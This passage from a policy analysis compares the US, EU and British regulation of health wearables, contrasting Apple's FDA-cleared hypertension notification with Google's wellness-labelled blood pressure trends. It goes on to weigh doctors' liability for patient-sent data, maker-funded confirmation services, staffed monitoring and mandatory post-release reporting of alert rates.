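AI coaches add another difficulty because the guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If a wearer asks a coach "Do I have hypertension?", a helpful answer would explain the disease and the threshold, but a wellness product's interface is not supposed to mention either.

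### Apple's notification and Google's monthly report

Google's Blood Pressure Trends is an example of the wellness route. The watch estimates trends from a month of pulse and movement data. In *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features on Pixel* (Thng, 2026), Google suggests that people who see a persistent rise change their habits, check their blood pressure with a home monitor or consult a professional. The page's small print describes the feature as "not a prescreener for hypertension".

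| | Apple's hypertension notification | Google's Blood Pressure Trends |
|---|---|---|
| US status | Cleared by the FDA | Wellness feature |
| What the wearer gets | A notification of possible hypertension, without a blood pressure figure | A monthly report on trends |
| Suggested next step | Seven days of cuff readings, then a clinician | Healthier habits, a home monitor or a professional |
| Error rates | In the FDA's public summary | No duty to publish them |
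| Harm after release | Apple must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | No such duty to the FDA |

Google's feature could be more accurate than Apple's. Android Authority reports that Google trained it on more than a billion minutes of data from over 500,000 people and tested it against 24-hour blood pressure monitors. If it performs as well as the Google detector described earlier, it will catch more cases than Apple's. But Apple's customers have published error rates because the FDA cleared its feature, while Google's customers depend on whatever Google decides to publish.

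Google presents the feature as a way to notice high blood pressure early, then says it is not for screening. This disclaimer may protect Google legally, but most wearers will probably still rely on the feature to notice high blood pressure.

### The case for lighter rules and the case against

Lighter rules let more people get these features sooner and for less money. FDA review takes time and money, and some companies choose to make wellness products to avoid it, according to *Wearable Technologies* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The sensors rarely hurt anyone. Many people with undiagnosed hypertension now get no warning, so delaying a useful feature also does harm.

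*Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* (Craven, 2026) summarises two *JAMA* papers on the subject. Gregory Curfman, the journal's executive editor, argues for reserving strict regulation for cases that clearly need it, and notes that current law excludes low-risk wellness software from the definition of a medical device. The FTC can still challenge a wellness company's health claims even if the FDA has done nothing (ArentFox Schiff's *The Wearables Tightrope*).

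In the other paper, John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, writes that full device review could stifle innovation, but that many users assume someone has rigorously evaluated any product that gives them health insights. He would require clearer labels, more evidence for products that influence decisions about seeking care, and more monitoring of popular products after release.

Whyte is right to focus on what people do with the output. In the cascade formula given earlier, nearly all the expected harm of a first test can come from the tests and treatment that follow it. The FDA's questions about piercing the skin and lasers cover only the harm of the first step, which for a watch is close to zero. Under those questions, a blood pressure feature would still count as low-risk even if thousands of people went to clinics because of wrong reports.

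But full FDA review wouldn't fix this by itself. The FDA cleared Apple's feature on evidence of how well it detects hypertension, without requiring Apple to show that its users would be healthier. The main benefits of review are tested and published error rates, and a duty to report some harms. Regulators could require published error rates for wellness products that estimate blood pressure but let companies sell them without individual review, which would preserve much of the speed of bringing them to market.

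### Rules in the EU and Britain

European regulators also start from the maker's intended purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers diagnostic software, including AI that analyses ECGs. Companies must put such software through a conformity assessment, obtain a CE mark and monitor it after sale, according to *Artificial Intelligence and ECG*. Software intended for lifestyle and well-being falls outside the regulation.

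British law similarly covers products that the manufacturer intends for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease (Hill Dickinson, *The rise of functional medicine and longevity*). General fitness trackers typically come under ordinary product safety and consumer law instead (Chollet, Curtis and Dennis, *Digital Healthcare 2025*, 2025). POSTnote 741 warns that consumer devices outside medical regulation may face "less scrutiny regarding safety, security, and health inequity issues" (quoted by Boxall). For example, no medical regulator has to check whether a wellness sensor works equally well on dark skin.

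A company can also take different regulatory routes in different countries. Google has a CE mark for a feature that detects a dangerous fall in blood oxygen and can call the emergency services. The FDA has not evaluated the feature, and Google offers it only in some European countries.

Recent British changes mostly concern medical devices. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to collect safety data, review it periodically and report serious incidents (Brabners' *MHRA to change medical device post market surveillance requirements*). In February 2026 the British regulator, the MHRA, opened a consultation on indefinitely recognising devices that comply with EU rules (Hill Dickinson's *MHRA*). That would save companies from repeating work, but would not affect a blood pressure report sold as a wellness feature.

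### Doctors' liability for data they did not request

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and harmed them as a result. When Graham showed his GP the alert, the duty was clear because he was already the GP's patient. The GP had to respond as a reasonable doctor would, which does not necessarily mean ordering every available test.

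Responsibility would be less clear if Graham had emailed five months of pulse data on a Friday evening and nobody had opened the file. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* says that responsibility for recordings that patients start themselves, particularly outside office hours, still needs clarifying. The Washington State Medical Association knew of no American case law on wearables and could not say whether monitoring a patient's own device creates a duty of care. It thought a duty may exist once the device is part of the patient's care plan (WSMA's *Wearable device technology in health care*).

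The question of who is responsible will matter more as health services start supplying wearables. A British health minister said in October 2025 that the government would make wearables available to patients who need them (Parallel Parliament's *Wearable Technology* (2025)). A clinic that gives someone a watch and asks for the readings will find it much harder to argue that it had no duty to look at them.

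Accepting data without a system for reading it may be the riskiest choice for a doctor. The malpractice insurer Coverys warns in *Wearable Technology* that unprepared practices could face claims for failing to monitor patients or missing a problem. The American Medical Association's *Here's how to make the most of patients' wearable data* advises doctors to tell patients beforehand which alerts will lead to action. It would also be sensible to tell patients in writing that nobody reads uploads at night or at weekends, though this might not protect a doctor in every case.

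Uncertainty about liability has practical effects even without lawsuits. One manufacturer told GAO that a wearable for estimating the risk of falls was not yet on the market because clinicians feared liability for alerts sent to patients. France has defined ways to pay doctors for wearable data, but French doctors worried most about liability and were the least likely of the six countries' doctors to use the data in their clinical work. Paying doctors may therefore not be enough to get them to use it.

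### A confirmation service paid for by the maker

A watch company could pay independent clinicians to check alerts before wearers go to their own doctors. The Apple Heart Study similarly offered free video appointments and ECG patches. At the study's alert rate, a million watches would produce about 5,200 rhythm alerts in the first four months. If a clinician charges $50 to read a set of watch ECGs, and a third of the wearers who receive alerts then need a $300 monitor, the average cost is $150 per alert. The total is $780,000, or 78 cents per watch.

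Hypertension alerts are far more common, with about 18% of participants in Apple's study getting one, but the check is simpler. Giving a $40 cuff to everyone who got an alert would cost about $7 per eligible wearer. These prices are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a large company could probably afford the first check.

The service might change how companies set the threshold, because a company that pays for every false alarm but nothing for a missed case has a reason to send fewer alerts. Companies already seem to favor sending fewer, so a regulator would also need to set a minimum sensitivity. The clinicians should be independent of the company, which would benefit if they confirmed more alerts.

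Some wearers will not use even a free service. In the Apple Heart Study, fewer than half of those alerted had the video appointment. A service that began with automatic prompts to take ECGs would probably reach more wearers, but the health service would still have to pay for treatment and for whatever later tests reveal.

### A staffed monitoring team

A monitoring team goes further by reading everything that patients send, as the nurses in EQUAL did. The 219 people in the watch group sent roughly 4,600 recordings in six months, if the average was close to the median of 21 per person. That is nearly 290 recordings for each of the 16 extra diagnoses, or almost ten hours of a nurse's time per extra diagnosis if each recording takes two minutes to read.

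That may be reasonable for older patients at high risk of stroke, but it would be a poor use of nurses for the general public. A million wearers who sent recordings at the same rate would need about 800 full-time nurses. Clinicians who had piloted wearables told GAO that using them can require new staff, new training and millions of dollars.

GAO describes a more promising use in people with chronic lung disease. A programme used readings from a chest patch to decide when to telephone patients. They had 65% fewer hospital admissions in the programme's first year than in the year before. That figure has no comparison group, and people often join such programmes after an unusually bad year, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. But these patients had a serious illness and a team that knew what to do about a change, and most watch owners have neither.

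### Required reporting after release

American makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. This can work well when a device causes harm directly. According to GAO, a manufacturer recalled several models of glucose sensor in 2026 that could give falsely low readings, after a report of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths. The harm from a watch alert is much harder to trace. If someone bleeds after taking an anticoagulant that a doctor prescribed two months after an alert, few people would think to report the watch.

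Companies should therefore have to report rates as well as individual injuries: how many users get alerts, how many alerts a doctor confirms, and how many people then have invasive tests or start long-term drugs. The audit of paid volunteers described earlier could supply these figures. Regular reports would also reveal *model drift*, in which an AI model becomes less accurate as its users or their illnesses change. Representatives of a medical association told GAO that such problems could go unnoticed for a long time.

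Small companies would find it harder to pay for reporting. A rule that applied only above a certain number of users would spare them while covering the products that can affect the most people. It should include wellness products that estimate medical measures, because otherwise companies could avoid the rule by labeling their products as wellness products. The FDA would also need enough staff to read the reports, and a shortage already limits its oversight of recalls. For some software, the agency would need new powers from Congress.

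Researchers would still need a comparison group to find out whether wearers are better off. Companies could create one quite cheaply when they release a feature in stages, by choosing at random which consenting users get it first. Researchers could then compare tests, treatment and illness in the two groups until everyone had the feature. A few months would be long enough to count extra appointments and scans, but not to find out whether the alerts prevent strokes.
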